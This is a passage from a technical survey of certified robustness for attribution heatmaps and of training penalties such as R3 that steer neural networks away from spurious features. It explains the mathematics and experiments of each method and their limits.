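Here $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the lower and upper limits on the gradient for feature $i$. The penalty is zero only if the bounds prove that the gradient is constant throughout the ball, so that the network is linear there. On a toy dataset with two features, the strongest settings produced a straight decision boundary. Ghitu and colleagues later used bounds of this kind to guide what models rely on.

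The experiments covered two financial datasets, handwritten digits and three sets of 28-by-28-pixel medical images. In the financial tests, the attacker tried to push gender into the five highest-scoring features, and only networks trained with the new penalty received certificates. In the digit tests, the attacker tried to move the heatmap to a small square in a corner of the image. Wicker and colleagues proved that, for fully connected networks, no possible input could produce such a heatmap. Each increase of 0.01 in the training radius lowered accuracy by about 2%.

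The medical results varied more. Accuracy fell by 3% on chest X-rays, 5% on skin images and 20% on blood cells. For blood cells, the share of images with a certificate rose from 0% to 73%. The ordinary X-ray network withstood the attacks well but got no useful certificate. It may be robust, but neither result proves or disproves this.

Some of the thresholds were lenient. For attacks without a target heatmap, Wicker and colleagues set the threshold by eye at twice the gradient's length. A gradient that turns from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ changes by only 1.4 times its length, so an attribution could pass this test even with its ranking reversed. The advantage over other training methods is smaller at smaller radii. In additional tests on digits and X-rays, a simple penalty on gradient size also produced some certificates.

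The networks were small. The convolutional ones had two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 100 units, and the method scales to networks with a little over half a million parameters. It can't handle pooling or batch normalisation, which are standard in image classifiers. Its bounds are too loose to use for networks as large as VGG-16, which Dombrowski and colleagues attacked in 2019.

Wicker and colleagues can also certify heatmaps against changes to the model's weights within a given range, which matters if the model's owner is the attacker. In the medical experiments, they certified heatmaps against any change of up to 2.5% in each weight. But an owner who wants to mislead an auditor can retrain the network and change the weights by much more.

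### Averaging over noisy copies

*Randomised smoothing* avoids the problem of depth by treating the network as a black box. It replaces the attribution $h(x)$, whose scores must lie between 0 and 1, with its average over noisy copies of the input:

$$\bar h_i(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[h_i(x + \eta)\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

This is the idea behind SmoothGrad, but here the average also gives a guarantee. The noisy copies of $x$ form a cloud, and the copies of a nearby input form another cloud that mostly overlaps with the first. The two averages therefore can't differ much, however wildly $h$ itself varies. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, prove that

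$$\big|\Phi^{-1}(\bar h_i(x+\delta)) - \Phi^{-1}(\bar h_i(x))\big| \le \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. They extended a result that Cohen and colleagues had proved for classifiers.

For example, if the attacker can move the input by a distance of up to $0.2\sigma$, a pixel with an average score of 0.8 can't fall below 0.73, and one with an average score of 0.6 can't rise above 0.68. The first pixel will therefore still outrank the second after any such attack.

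Comparisons like this give a lower bound on top-k intersection. If the pixel ranked $i$ is certain to stay ahead of the one ranked $2k - i$, at least $i$ of the top $k$ pixels must stay in the top $k$. For example, when $k = 10$ and $i = 7$, the comparison is between the 7th and 13th pixels. If only six of the original top ten stayed, four newcomers would have replaced the others, and at least one would have come from rank 14 or lower. But the original top seven would all still outrank that newcomer, so all seven would be in the top ten too, contradicting the assumption that only six stayed.

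In practice one has to estimate the average from a finite sample, and a precise estimate takes many noisy copies of the image. An ImageNet picture has $224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ colour values. With 50 noisy copies, the number that Smilkov and colleagues suggested for SmoothGrad, each average needs a margin of error of 0.395 for all the margins to hold at once with 95% confidence. Two scores would then have to differ by at least 0.79, on a scale from 0 to 1, before one could certify their order. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies, which reduced the margin to 0.031.

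Even so, SmoothGrad's certificates guaranteed almost nothing. Levine and colleagues' *Sparsified SmoothGrad* gives a fixed share of the pixels in each noisy copy, say the top 10%, a score of 1 and the rest 0, then averages across copies. A pixel's final score is then the share of noisy copies in which it made the top 10%. This gave useful certificates for a pre-trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a network far too large for interval bounds. It probably helps because a few extreme scores otherwise squeeze all the others towards zero. A version that kept graded scores but capped the top 1% did almost as well, but without the cap it could certify almost nothing.

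An attribution with a poor certificate isn't necessarily fragile, though. When Levine and colleagues averaged squared gradients, the best certificate guaranteed an overlap of only 0.02%. But under actual attacks on CIFAR-10 images, averaging squared gradients held up about as well as the sparsified method.

The certificates also cover only tiny changes to the image. Levine and colleagues used a radius of 0.03, measured as Euclidean distance with colour values from 0 to 1. Within this radius, an attacker could change at most 58 of the 150,528 colour values by one brightness level. Changing all of them by 8 levels, as the 2017 attacks could, gives a distance of about 12, or 400 times the radius. Changing them all by one level gives 1.5, so even resaving the image as a JPEG could easily exceed the certified radius.

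### Certifying each pixel

A guaranteed overlap of 60% doesn't tell a radiologist which 60% of the highlighted pixels to trust. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify the pixels one by one. They compute the attribution on 100 noisy copies of an image and mark the top $K$% of pixels in each. If a pixel is in the top $K$% with probability above a threshold $\tau$, they certify it as important. If it is outside the top $K$% with probability above $\tau$, they certify it as unimportant. Otherwise they abstain. The verdict on a certified pixel holds for every change to the image of length less than

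$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

With their default settings of $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, the radius is 0.10 and the statistical confidence is 99.9%. If colour values again run from 0 to 1, this radius allows about 650 of them to change by one level each.

Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers: two ResNets, a Wide ResNet, VGG-11 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They used 100 images that both ResNet-18 and VGG-11 had classified with high confidence. When they computed attributions for individual input pixels on ResNet-18, the largest share of certified pixels came from RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records how the output changes. Layer-wise relevance propagation came second, and the plain gradient and integrated gradients had shares close to zero.

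This is a problem for certifying the gradient, the attribution that the simplest training penalties use. But it doesn't show that the gradient changes within the radius of 0.10. The noise has a standard deviation of about 38 brightness levels per colour value, far more than any change the certificate covers. An attribution that is steady within the radius but varies under this much noise would get no certificate.

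Attributions that never change also get a high certified share. Anani and colleagues repeated the test with attributions for the network's last spatial layer, enlarged to the size of the image. The gradient now had one of the highest certified shares on ResNet-18, because it produced almost the same grid pattern for every image. To test whether the certified pixels were in the right place, they combined four images of different classes into one picture. For the gradient, the pixels certified as important lay in the correct quarter no more often than expected by chance.

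Such a certificate therefore can't establish fidelity. Anani and colleagues tested fidelity separately by deleting certified pixels and measuring the model's confidence. At the input layer, confidence fell fastest for RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation. At the last layer, it also fell steeply for the gradient's meaningless grid, probably because deleting pixels in a grid disrupts the image regardless of where the evidence is.

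Certifying a larger radius takes more samples. When Anani and colleagues raised $\tau$ to 0.95, no method had any certified pixels left. Even if a pixel gets the same verdict in all 100 copies, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that the probability of that verdict is above 0.93. More copies would help, but RISE already requires 6,000 runs of the classifier for each heatmap, or 600,000 for one certified image.

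The guarantee covers only the smoothed heatmap, not the diagnosis or the ordinary heatmap that a hospital's software might display. A hospital can get a similar guarantee for the diagnosis by deploying a smoothed classifier, which returns the most common prediction over noisy copies of the input. But the smoothed classifier is a different model from the original, and a certificate for it doesn't show that the hospital is using it.

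### Making changed words show up

The attacks described so far change the explanation but keep the prediction. An attacker might instead want to change the prediction and hide which features caused the change. For instance, someone could replace a few words in a review so that a classifier gets it wrong, while the attribution gives those words low scores. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) proves a limit on how well this can work for one type of model, the random subspace ensemble.

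Such an ensemble takes many random sets of $k$ words from the text and masks all the other words. A base classifier labels each version, and the most common label wins. EnsembleSHAP scores word $i$, in a text of $d$ words, by how often the sets that contain it vote for the winning label $\hat y$:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{d}\,\Pr\big(\text{the set votes for } \hat y \;\big|\; \text{the set contains word } i\big)$$

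The ensemble has already collected these votes, so the scores require almost no extra computation. They rank the words in the same order as the ensemble's Shapley values, which would take far more computation.

The guarantee holds because changing a word affects only the sets that contain it. Suppose a text has five words and the ensemble uses all ten possible pairs, of which eight vote "positive" and two vote "negative". An attacker changes the first word, which appears in four pairs. To give "negative" a majority, all four pairs must switch to "negative", so the changed word then has four negative votes. Any other word can have at most three, one from its pair with the changed word and two from the original negative pairs, so the changed word must rank first.

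If the original vote had been six to four, the attacker might have needed to switch only two pairs, and the changed word could have ranked below another. In general, the theorem guarantees that whenever the label flips, a minimum number of the changed words will be among the top $e$. This minimum depends on the original votes and the number of words the attacker may change. The guarantee is stronger when the original vote is more lopsided.

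Wang and Jia computed certificates for ensembles built on BERT, a language model from 2018, in three text classification tasks. The ensembles used 10,000 sets of words per text, each containing 20% of the text's words. The share of changed words that the explanation was guaranteed to include rose as the explanation listed more words, and fell as the attacker could change more.

Wang and Jia also ran actual attacks. In one, they inserted trigger words that an attacker had taught the model to respond to during training. On film reviews, EnsembleSHAP's top five words included 89% of the triggers, compared with 49% for the Shapley value. This comparison favours EnsembleSHAP because, to save time, they computed the Shapley value for the base classifier rather than for the ensemble that made the predictions.

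The guarantee applies only if the label changes, so it does not cover an attack that alters the explanation alone. It also does not cover attacks on an ordinary classifier. To benefit, a company would have to deploy the ensemble and run the base classifier many times for every text.

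## Penalising attributions on irrelevant features

A certificate can prove that a heatmap is stable, but a stable heatmap may still highlight the hospital tag. To make the model itself ignore the tag, a developer can add an *attribution penalty* to the training loss, a term that grows with the attribution given to masked features. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, reason that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, constraining the explanations should change the behaviour as well. Applied to masks, the argument goes:

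1. The attribution on the masked features shows how much the model relies on them.
2. The penalty lowers this attribution.
3. Therefore the model comes to rely on them less.

An attribution does not always show whether a network relies on a feature; the saturated functions and feature-hiding logits in earlier sections are counterexamples. Penalising the attribution makes such cases more worrying, because training then favours any network with a low attribution on the feature, including one that still uses it.

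The penalty lowers the attribution most reliably at the training images. The gradient can still be large a short distance away, as the next section explains. If the masks are incomplete, a network that stops using the masked tag can switch to an unmasked shortcut. A later section covers experiments that test directly whether guided models still rely on irrelevant features, by changing the inputs and observing the output.

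### The R3 loss

Ross and colleagues' method, known as R3, minimises

$$-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log p_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_{n,i}\Big(m_{ni}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{ni}}\sum_k\log p_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2$$

Here $p_{nk}$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$ on example $n$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first term is the cross-entropy loss, which rewards right answers. The second is the attribution penalty, which sums the squares of the input gradient's entries where the mask $m$ is 1. The third is weight decay.

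The penalty differentiates log-probabilities, not logits, so adding a function to every logit can't fool it. It also avoids the saturation that the softmax causes. With two classes, a logit difference $z$ and a probability $p$ for one class, the derivative of the summed log-probabilities is

$$(1-2p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}$$

For the toy pneumonia detector at $(1,1)$, where the gradient of the probability is close to zero, the R3 penalty on the hospital tag is still 24.9 before multiplying by $\lambda_1$. But the derivative in the formula is zero at $p = ½$ however much the model relies on the tag, so the penalty has no effect on a two-class example that lies exactly on the decision boundary. Ross and colleagues found the sum over classes slightly more stable than the log-probability of the predicted class alone, though both worked about equally well.

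Later papers often simplify the penalty. For example, Ghitu and colleagues write it as $\lambda\,\|m \odot \nabla_x f(x)\|_2^2$. This form makes a single training step easy to follow. In our example, the toy detector has weights $w = (2, 5)$, the X-ray is at $(1,1)$ with the label "pneumonia", the mask is $(0,1)$, and $\lambda$ and the learning rate are both 0.1.

1. The forward pass gives a logit of 7 and a cross-entropy of 0.0009.
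2. A backward pass from the output to the input gives the gradient $(w_1, w_2) = (2, 5)$.
3. The mask removes the first entry, so the penalty is $0.1\,w_2^2 = 2.5$.
4. A second backward pass, from the total loss to the weights, gives a derivative of about 1 for $w_2$. The derivative for $w_1$ is about −0.0009 and comes from the cross-entropy alone.
5. The update changes the weights to about $(2.0001, 4.9001)$.

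R3 needs two backward passes, where ordinary training needs one, because its loss already contains a derivative with respect to the input, and the update differentiates this again with respect to the weights. Within each linear piece of a ReLU network, the gradient stays the same as the input moves. This hampered the attackers in an earlier section, but it doesn't hamper R3, because the gradient still changes with the weights.

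As $w_2$ shrinks over many steps, the cross-entropy rises and pushes $w_1$ up if cloudy lungs also predict the label. In this linear model, a smaller $w_2$ lowers attribution and reliance equally at every input, so the guidance argument holds exactly.

Choosing $\lambda_1$ is hard because the usual method is to pick the value with the best accuracy on held-out data, which normally contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the penalty and the cross-entropy are about the same size. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference to the network, but a much larger $\lambda_1$ reduced its accuracy to chance.

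### The original experiments

Ross and colleagues used small networks, with hidden layers of 50 and 30 units, and data that offered two ways to get the right answer. In one class of *Toy Color*, a set of 5-by-5 colour images, the four corner pixels matched and the three top-middle pixels all had different colours. Images in the other class had neither property. The networks consistently learned the corner rule, but masking the corners made them learn the top-middle rule instead. This needed masks on about 1,000 images (5% of the dataset), or on only 50 if every training batch contained some of them.

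The *Iris-Cancer* dataset joins a table of flower measurements to a table of tumour measurements, so that either set of features predicts the label. Accuracy was 92%, and fell to 81% when the flower features were removed from the test data. After training with a mask on the flower features, accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

*Decoy MNIST* consists of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square reveals the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. With the penalty, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reaches on plain digits.

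The flower and digit tests change the masked features and measure the effect on predictions, so they are evidence about what the model relies on, not just about its heatmaps. They are also easy cases, because the researchers planted the shortcuts themselves and knew exactly where to put the masks.

Ross and colleagues also tried working without annotated masks. They trained a network, masked the features with the largest gradients, trained another network, and repeated this to produce several models for an expert to choose from. On the decoy digits, one round restored ordinary accuracy, although the last networks in the series sometimes relied on the grey squares again.

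### Changing the attribution

*Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) replaces the gradient with *contextual decomposition*, which splits the value of every unit into a part that comes from a chosen group of features and a remainder. Each logit is then $\beta + \gamma$, where $\beta$ is the group's score and $\gamma$ is the remainder. For the toy detector at $(1,1)$, the tag's $\beta$ is 5 and $\gamma$ is 2. The penalty is the distance between $\beta$ and a target, and the target is zero for a group that the network should ignore.

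These scores come from the forward pass, so training needs no second differentiation. Developers can also freeze the early layers of a pre-trained network and train only the last few, which takes little compute. This advantage disappears when the whole network has to train. On a small digit network, Rieger and colleagues measured 4.7 seconds per epoch without a penalty, 11.2 with R3 and 17.1 with contextual decomposition.

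A more distinctive advantage is that the penalty can target combinations of features. In *ColorMNIST*, every digit has its own colour in training, and the test set inverts the colours. No mask can separate colour from shape, because the same pixels carry both. Rieger and colleagues instead penalised the contributions of single pixels, which show colour but not shape. Accuracy stayed at 0.2% with R3 but rose to 31.0% with their penalty, a large improvement that is still poor for digit recognition.

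Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, object to the gradient because of saturation. Their *expected gradients* averages integrated gradients over baselines $x'$ drawn from the training data:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

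where $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Consider the saturated function $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$, with baselines of 0 and 2 equally likely. Integrated gradients gives 1 from the lower baseline and 0 from the upper one, so expected gradients gives ½, while the plain gradient is 0. A precise average would make training very slow, but Erion and colleagues found that a single random draw per image was enough, because the errors average out over many steps. This adds only one gradient calculation to each step.

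Expected gradients is complete and linear, so the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to it. We therefore can't infer from a low score on the tag how the output responds to small changes in the tag.

Erion and colleagues also generalise the penalty to an *attribution prior*, which can be any differentiable function of the scores. One example penalises differences between the scores of neighbouring pixels. On CIFAR-10, it more than doubled accuracy under heavy noise but lowered accuracy without noise from 93% to 85%. Such a prior needs no masks, but it does not steer the network towards the lungs rather than the hospital tag.

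Rieger and colleagues left expected gradients out of their skin-cancer experiment because, they said, it was too slow and used too much memory. Erion and colleagues reply that errors in Rieger's reimplementation caused the difference in speed, and that their own method often trains faster.

Shao and colleagues (2021) based their penalty on influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if one training example counted slightly more. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues) leaves this method out of its comparison because the code wasn't public and would have been hard to recreate, so it's unclear how well the method performs against the others.

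### Changing the annotation

*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) brings a person into the training loop. The model picks an example, predicts its label and shows an explanation. If the label is right but the explanation is wrong, the person marks the parts that shouldn't matter, and the model trains again with this correction.

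The correction can serve as a mask for R3. Schramowski and colleagues apply the R3 penalty to the gradient at the last convolutional layer instead of the input. The correction can also be used to make *counterexamples*, which are copies of the image with the same label and random values in the marked parts. On a decoy version of Fashion-MNIST, with simulated users who never made mistakes, test accuracy was 48% without corrections. It rose to 82% with one counterexample per image, and to 85% with three per image or with R3.

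Counterexamples don't depend much on the guidance argument. The attribution only has to reveal the problem, and the new data then make the marked feature useless for predicting the label. The method also works for models without gradients. But someone has to decide what to replace the marked parts with, which R3 doesn't require.

In another test, a network recognised horse photographs by a source tag in the bottom left corner. After training with R3, its heatmap no longer highlighted the tag, and its accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. The drop in accuracy is consistent with the network losing a useful shortcut. The heatmap is weak evidence that the network stopped using the tag, because the penalty had trained it to produce a heatmap that didn't highlight the tag.

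Exact masks take a long time to draw, so Rao and colleagues (2023) use bounding boxes, which are defined by just two corners. But a round skin lesion fills only about 79% of the square around it, so a penalty applied only outside the box misses the background that makes up about a fifth of the box. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, add that even an accurate outline of an object may not match the evidence a network uses.

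### Matching the relevant features instead

R3 only reduces attribution on irrelevant features. A developer could instead train the model so that its whole heatmap more closely matches an annotated map of the relevant features, an approach Dembinsky and colleagues call *alignment*. Ross and colleagues decided against this because the gradient on relevant features should be small when an example is far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large it should be elsewhere.

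Alignment is also a stricter requirement than most annotators intend. A radiologist who outlines both lungs means that the evidence lies somewhere inside them, not that every lung pixel matters equally. A network that correctly used one cloudy patch would still be penalised for ignoring the rest. Selvaraju and colleagues relax this requirement by penalising only disagreements about which regions matter more than others.

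Penalising attributions on irrelevant features has the opposite weakness, because a network can lower the penalty by shrinking its gradient everywhere, including on the lungs. In Dembinsky and colleagues' experiments, described in a later section, both approaches improved the plausibility of the heatmaps more than the models' behaviour.

Occasionally a developer wants to raise a feature's attribution score. Rieger and colleagues did this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, using a penalty that encouraged the network to give race more weight so that it could learn how race relates to the other features. Among black defendants who did not reoffend, the network recommended incarceration for 47% with ordinary training, 44% with race hidden and 39% with the penalty.

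### The image test beds

Two different datasets are called Decoy-MNIST. In the version by Ross and colleagues, the decoy is a 4-by-4 square in a corner, about 2% of the pixels. Heo and colleagues placed each digit next to a plain area of equal size whose colour reveals the label, and randomly swapped the two halves. The shortcut therefore covers half of the image. In their test images, the colour is always that of a wrong digit, so a network that used only the colour would score 0%, compared with roughly 10% when the decoy is random.

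| Training | Corner patch (Rieger and colleagues) | Decoy half (Heo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 60.1% | 15.1% |
| R3 | 99.0% | 72.5% |
| Contextual decomposition | 97.2% | 14.5% |

Scores from the two versions can't be compared, even for the same method, partly because the two teams used different networks. The corner version is now so easy that it doesn't separate good methods from mediocre ones, so Heo and colleagues made theirs harder. On the harder version, the best R3 network had a tiny gradient on the decoy half (a median length of 0.0023), but this was still about a quarter of its gradient on the digit, so R3 had apparently shrunk both.

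The ISIC dataset contains 21,654 photographs of skin lesions, 2,282 of them malignant. About half of the benign images show a colourful patch next to the lesion, and none of the malignant ones do. Rieger and colleagues made the masks automatically by dividing each image into segments and marking those whose colour was far from that of typical Caucasian skin.

Rieger and colleagues used a pre-trained network and measured AUC on test images without patches. Training with the contextual decomposition penalty scored 0.89, compared with 0.87 for ordinary training. Leaving the patched images out of the training data scored 0.88, so the penalty was only slightly better than this much simpler remedy. R3 scored only 0.75, but memory limits forced them to use small batches, and they couldn't try many settings.

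Heo and colleagues trained a smaller network from scratch and reported *worst-group accuracy*, the model's lowest accuracy on any of three groups: benign images with a patch, benign images without one, and malignant images. R3 raised accuracy on benign images without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but lowered it on malignant images from 79.6% to 63.2%, which is a bad trade in cancer screening. Worst-group accuracy rose from 55.9% to 60.2%, but the standard deviation over three runs was 7.4 points, so the rise could be chance.

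The skin images also show that a mask can miss irrelevant features. Rieger and colleagues noticed that rulers appeared in roughly 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones, because doctors often measure a lesion they have diagnosed as cancer. Their networks learned to use the rulers both with and without the penalty on patches.

The plant dataset comes from Schramowski and colleagues, who photographed discs of sugar beet leaf, some infected with a fungus, lying on a nutrient gel. Networks trained on hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than a colour photograph, distinguished infected from healthy leaves with 99% accuracy, but their heatmaps highlighted the gel. R3 lowered the accuracy to 95%. To measure reliance on the background, Schramowski and colleagues painted it a uniform colour. With the average background colour, the ordinary network scored 81% and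 the guided one 87%. With the average colour of the whole image, the scores were 50% and 82%. The guided network did better both times, but the choice of colour alone changed the ordinary network's score by 31 points.

*Salient ImageNet*, by Singla and Feizi, has 52,521 photographs in 232 classes, with annotations of the relevant (core) and irrelevant (spurious) regions. Its usual measure is *relative core sensitivity*. Let $a_{\text{irr}}$ be the model's accuracy with random noise on the irrelevant regions, $a_{\text{core}}$ its accuracy with noise on the core regions, and $\bar a$ the average of the two. The score is

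$$\mathrm{RCS} = 100 \cdot \frac{a_{\text{irr}} - a_{\text{core}}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1 - \bar a)}$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average accuracy, so the maximum score is 100. A score of 0 means that noise lowers accuracy equally in the core and irrelevant regions. If accuracy is 90% with noise on the irrelevant regions and 70% with noise on the core, the score is 50. But accuracies of 99% and 97% also give 50, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean a large difference in behaviour. The score also depends on the size of the regions, because noise over a large area tends to lower accuracy more than noise over a small one.

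Heo and colleagues tested a pre-trained ResNet-18 on six of the classes. R3 raised relative core sensitivity from 47.9 to 52.5 but lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3%. When they added stronger noise to the irrelevant regions, the R3 network lost 6.1 points of accuracy and the ordinary network lost 8.9. The ordinary network was still more accurate, at 87.5% compared with 82.2%.

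## Why a small gradient at the training points is not enough

Suppose a masked feature $z$ records whether an X-ray has a hospital tag, so it is always 0 or 1 in the training data. Take a model whose output is

$$f(z) = 3z^2 - 2z^3$$

The output is 0 without the tag and 1 with it, so the tag determines the output. But the gradient is $6z(1-z)$, which is zero at both $z=0$ and $z=1$. R3 penalises the squared gradient on masked features at the training points, so its penalty for this model is exactly zero. The output changes between $z=0$ and $z=1$, where there are no training images.

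A more robust gradient doesn't necessarily help. Two ReLU units are enough to build a similar function:

$$f(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2z - 0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2z - 1.5)$$

Both units are off at $z = 0$ and on at $z = 1$, where their slopes cancel. The output again goes from 0 to 1, but the gradient is now zero everywhere within 0.25 of $z = 0$ or $z = 1$. The gradient fragility at the training points is therefore also zero for any radius below 0.25.

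### Smoothness and its cost

Functions like these have to bend sharply. A smooth function that rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1, with zero slope at both ends, must have a curvature of at least 4 somewhere, and the cubic reaches 6. If training kept the curvature below 4, a zero gradient at the training points would rule out this shortcut.

Heo and colleagues make a more general argument of this kind using Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and fitting it to data gives a weighted average of the functions that agree with the data. Its *length scale* $\theta$ sets how far an input has to move before the output can change much. In their setting, there are two features and the second is irrelevant. Each feature has its own length scale, drawn at random so that $1/\theta^2$ is $\alpha/\beta$ on average. They fit the process to the labels and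 also require $\partial f/\partial x_2 = 0$ at every training point, which is the result R3 aims for. Their Theorem 1 then gives a lower bound on the effect of moving the irrelevant feature by $\delta$:

$$f(x_1, x_2+\delta) - f(x_1, x_2) \;\ge\; \frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\,\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6 + \delta x_1^2 x_2^5\big)$$

where $\Theta$ means "proportional to". The factor that matters is $\alpha/\beta$. It has to be tiny for the bound to be small, which means long length scales and a very smooth function. Heo and colleagues conclude that insensitivity at the training points spreads to other inputs only if the whole function is very smooth.

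The formula can't hold for every dataset. If all the labels are zero, the fitted function is zero everywhere, so moving $x_2$ doesn't change the output. The proof also assumes that $\delta$ is much smaller than the distance to any training point, so it covers only small steps far from the data. The conclusion is still reasonable, because the curvature argument above also supports it.

In an appendix, Heo and colleagues study two-layer ReLU networks whose gradient on the masked features is zero at the training points. They state that moving those features changes the output by an amount that scales with the size of the move and the sum of the squared weights, but their derivation supports this only as an upper limit. The same limit holds for any two-layer ReLU network, whatever its gradient, so the guarantee comes from small weights and not from the gradient penalty.

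A three-layer network trained on points in a plane illustrates the problem. Only the horizontal position should matter, so training penalises the vertical gradient. Without weight decay, the decision boundary is nearly vertical beside every training point but curves in the gaps between them, so moving a point straight up can change its class. Strong weight decay straightens the boundary.

The trouble with this fix is that weight decay smooths the function along relevant features as well. If the right answer depends on a relevant feature through $\sin(4x_1)$, the model needs a curvature of 16, and a limit of 4 would prevent it from learning the task. With a Gaussian process, one could give the irrelevant feature a long length scale and the relevant one a short scale. Neural networks have no such setting for each feature. (If the tag covered the same pixels in every image, a developer could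 just delete those pixels. Masks are more useful when it moves around.)

Later experiments suggest that weight decay matters a great deal in practice. Ghitu and colleagues trained networks on the corner-patch version of Decoy-MNIST, varying the weight decay and the share of training images with masks. For R3 and the other older methods they tested, accuracy fell quickly as weight decay moved away from its best value, but hardly changed with the share of images that had masks. The researchers suspect that weight decay, more than the masks, may explain many of the earlier results. The masks mattered somewhat more on a harder dataset of skin images with added colour patches.

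### Training the prediction instead of the attribution

Heo and colleagues propose dropping the attribution from the loss. If a feature is irrelevant, changing it shouldn't change the prediction, and adversarial training can enforce this directly. They restrict the attacker to the masked features and minimise

$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \alpha \max_{\|\xi\|_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x + m \odot \xi), y\big)$$

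Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the new term, and $\kappa$ is the largest change allowed to any masked feature.

Ordinary adversarial training has to keep changes small, because a large change could alter what the image shows. Here large changes are safe, since the digit or the lung stays the same whatever changes inside the mask. Large changes are also necessary, because with $\kappa = 0.2$ no allowed change affects the output of the two-unit ReLU model at a training point, while with $\kappa = 1$ the attacker can add or remove the tag.

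The maximum is hard to compute exactly, so Heo and colleagues try three approximations. *Avg-Ex* adds random noise to the masked features several times and averages the loss. *PGD-Ex* searches for the worst change with seven gradient steps, but may miss it. *IBP-Ex* uses interval bounds, so it can overestimate the worst loss but never underestimate it. It lets each masked feature vary by up to $\kappa$ in either direction and computes lower and upper bounds on each logit. It then computes the loss using the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bounds for all the others.

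For the toy detector $2x_1 + 5x_2$, a healthy X-ray at $(0, 0)$ with $\kappa = 1$ allows the tag's brightness to range from −1 to 1, so the pneumonia logit lies between −5 and 5. IBP-Ex computes the loss at 5, the worst case for a healthy image, and gets about 5.0. Training reduces this loss by shrinking the weight on the tag. If the loss falls below $\log 2$, or about 0.69, no allowed change to the masked features can alter the predicted label for that training image. This certificate does not cover new images.

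In the experiment with points in a plane, IBP-Ex produced nearly vertical boundaries without any weight decay. Theorem 2 is meant to explain this. It uses the same Gaussian process, but now the bound is an upper one:

$$\big|f(x_1, x_2+\delta) - f(x_1, x_2)\big| \;\le\; 2C\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\delta_{\max}\,f_{\max}$$

$f_{\max}$ is the largest output, and $\delta_{\max}$ is the furthest that any input lies from its nearest training point along $x_2$. $C$ is the furthest that any input lies, also along $x_2$, from the nearest input on which the trained model has a low loss. If training succeeds everywhere, $C$ is zero. A developer can therefore lower the bound by reducing $C$ without changing $\alpha/\beta$, so the function can still bend along the relevant feature.

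The theorem takes $C$ as given, though, so it doesn't show that robust training makes $C$ small. Nothing else in the bound is specific to robust training. Whether PGD-Ex or IBP-Ex makes $C$ small in a real network is an empirical question.

The methods also differ in training time. On the ISIC skin images, training took 2.2 times as long as usual with IBP-Ex, 2.3 times with R3 and 4.9 times with PGD-Ex. But Heo and colleagues recommend IBP-Ex only for networks with fewer than about four layers, because interval bounds widen with depth. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) reports that in a PreActResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, an interval-based loss exceeded $10^{17}$ in the first epoch of one run, and attempts to train on that loss alone ended in numerical errors.

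### Many copies of the label

Robust training has its own weakness when there are many irrelevant features. In Proposition 1, Heo and colleagues consider a linear model that predicts a number $y$ from $D + 1$ features. The first $D$ are irrelevant but exactly equal to $y$ in the training data. The last is relevant but noisy, and equals $y$ plus noise with variance $1/K$. ($K$ is called the *precision*.) Avg-Ex then gives the relevant feature a weight of

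$$w_{\text{relevant}} = \frac{K}{K + D}$$

and each irrelevant feature a weight of $1/(K + D)$.

The proof sets the variance of the added noise to 1, so each irrelevant feature is a noisy copy of $y$ with precision 1. The best way to combine independent noisy copies is to weight each by its precision. With $K = 10$ and $D = 390$, the relevant feature gets a weight of 0.025 and the irrelevant ones share the remaining 0.975. Each irrelevant feature is much noisier than the relevant one, but averaging 390 of them removes most of the noise.

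More noise would help. With variance $\sigma^2$, the weight becomes $K/(K + D/\sigma^2)$, which reaches one half in this example at $\sigma \approx 6.2$. However, the proof leaves out the ordinary loss on unaltered inputs, which favours the irrelevant features even more because they predict perfectly on those inputs.

Proposition 1 covers only random noise, and the effect of a worst-case attack is much harder to average away. In the example, adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each of the 390 irrelevant features typically moves the model's output by about 0.05, because the changes mostly cancel. An attacker who moves all of these features by 1 in the same direction changes the output by 0.975. For PGD-Ex and IBP-Ex, Heo and colleagues argue less formally that the worst case is hard to find or bound when there are many irrelevant features.

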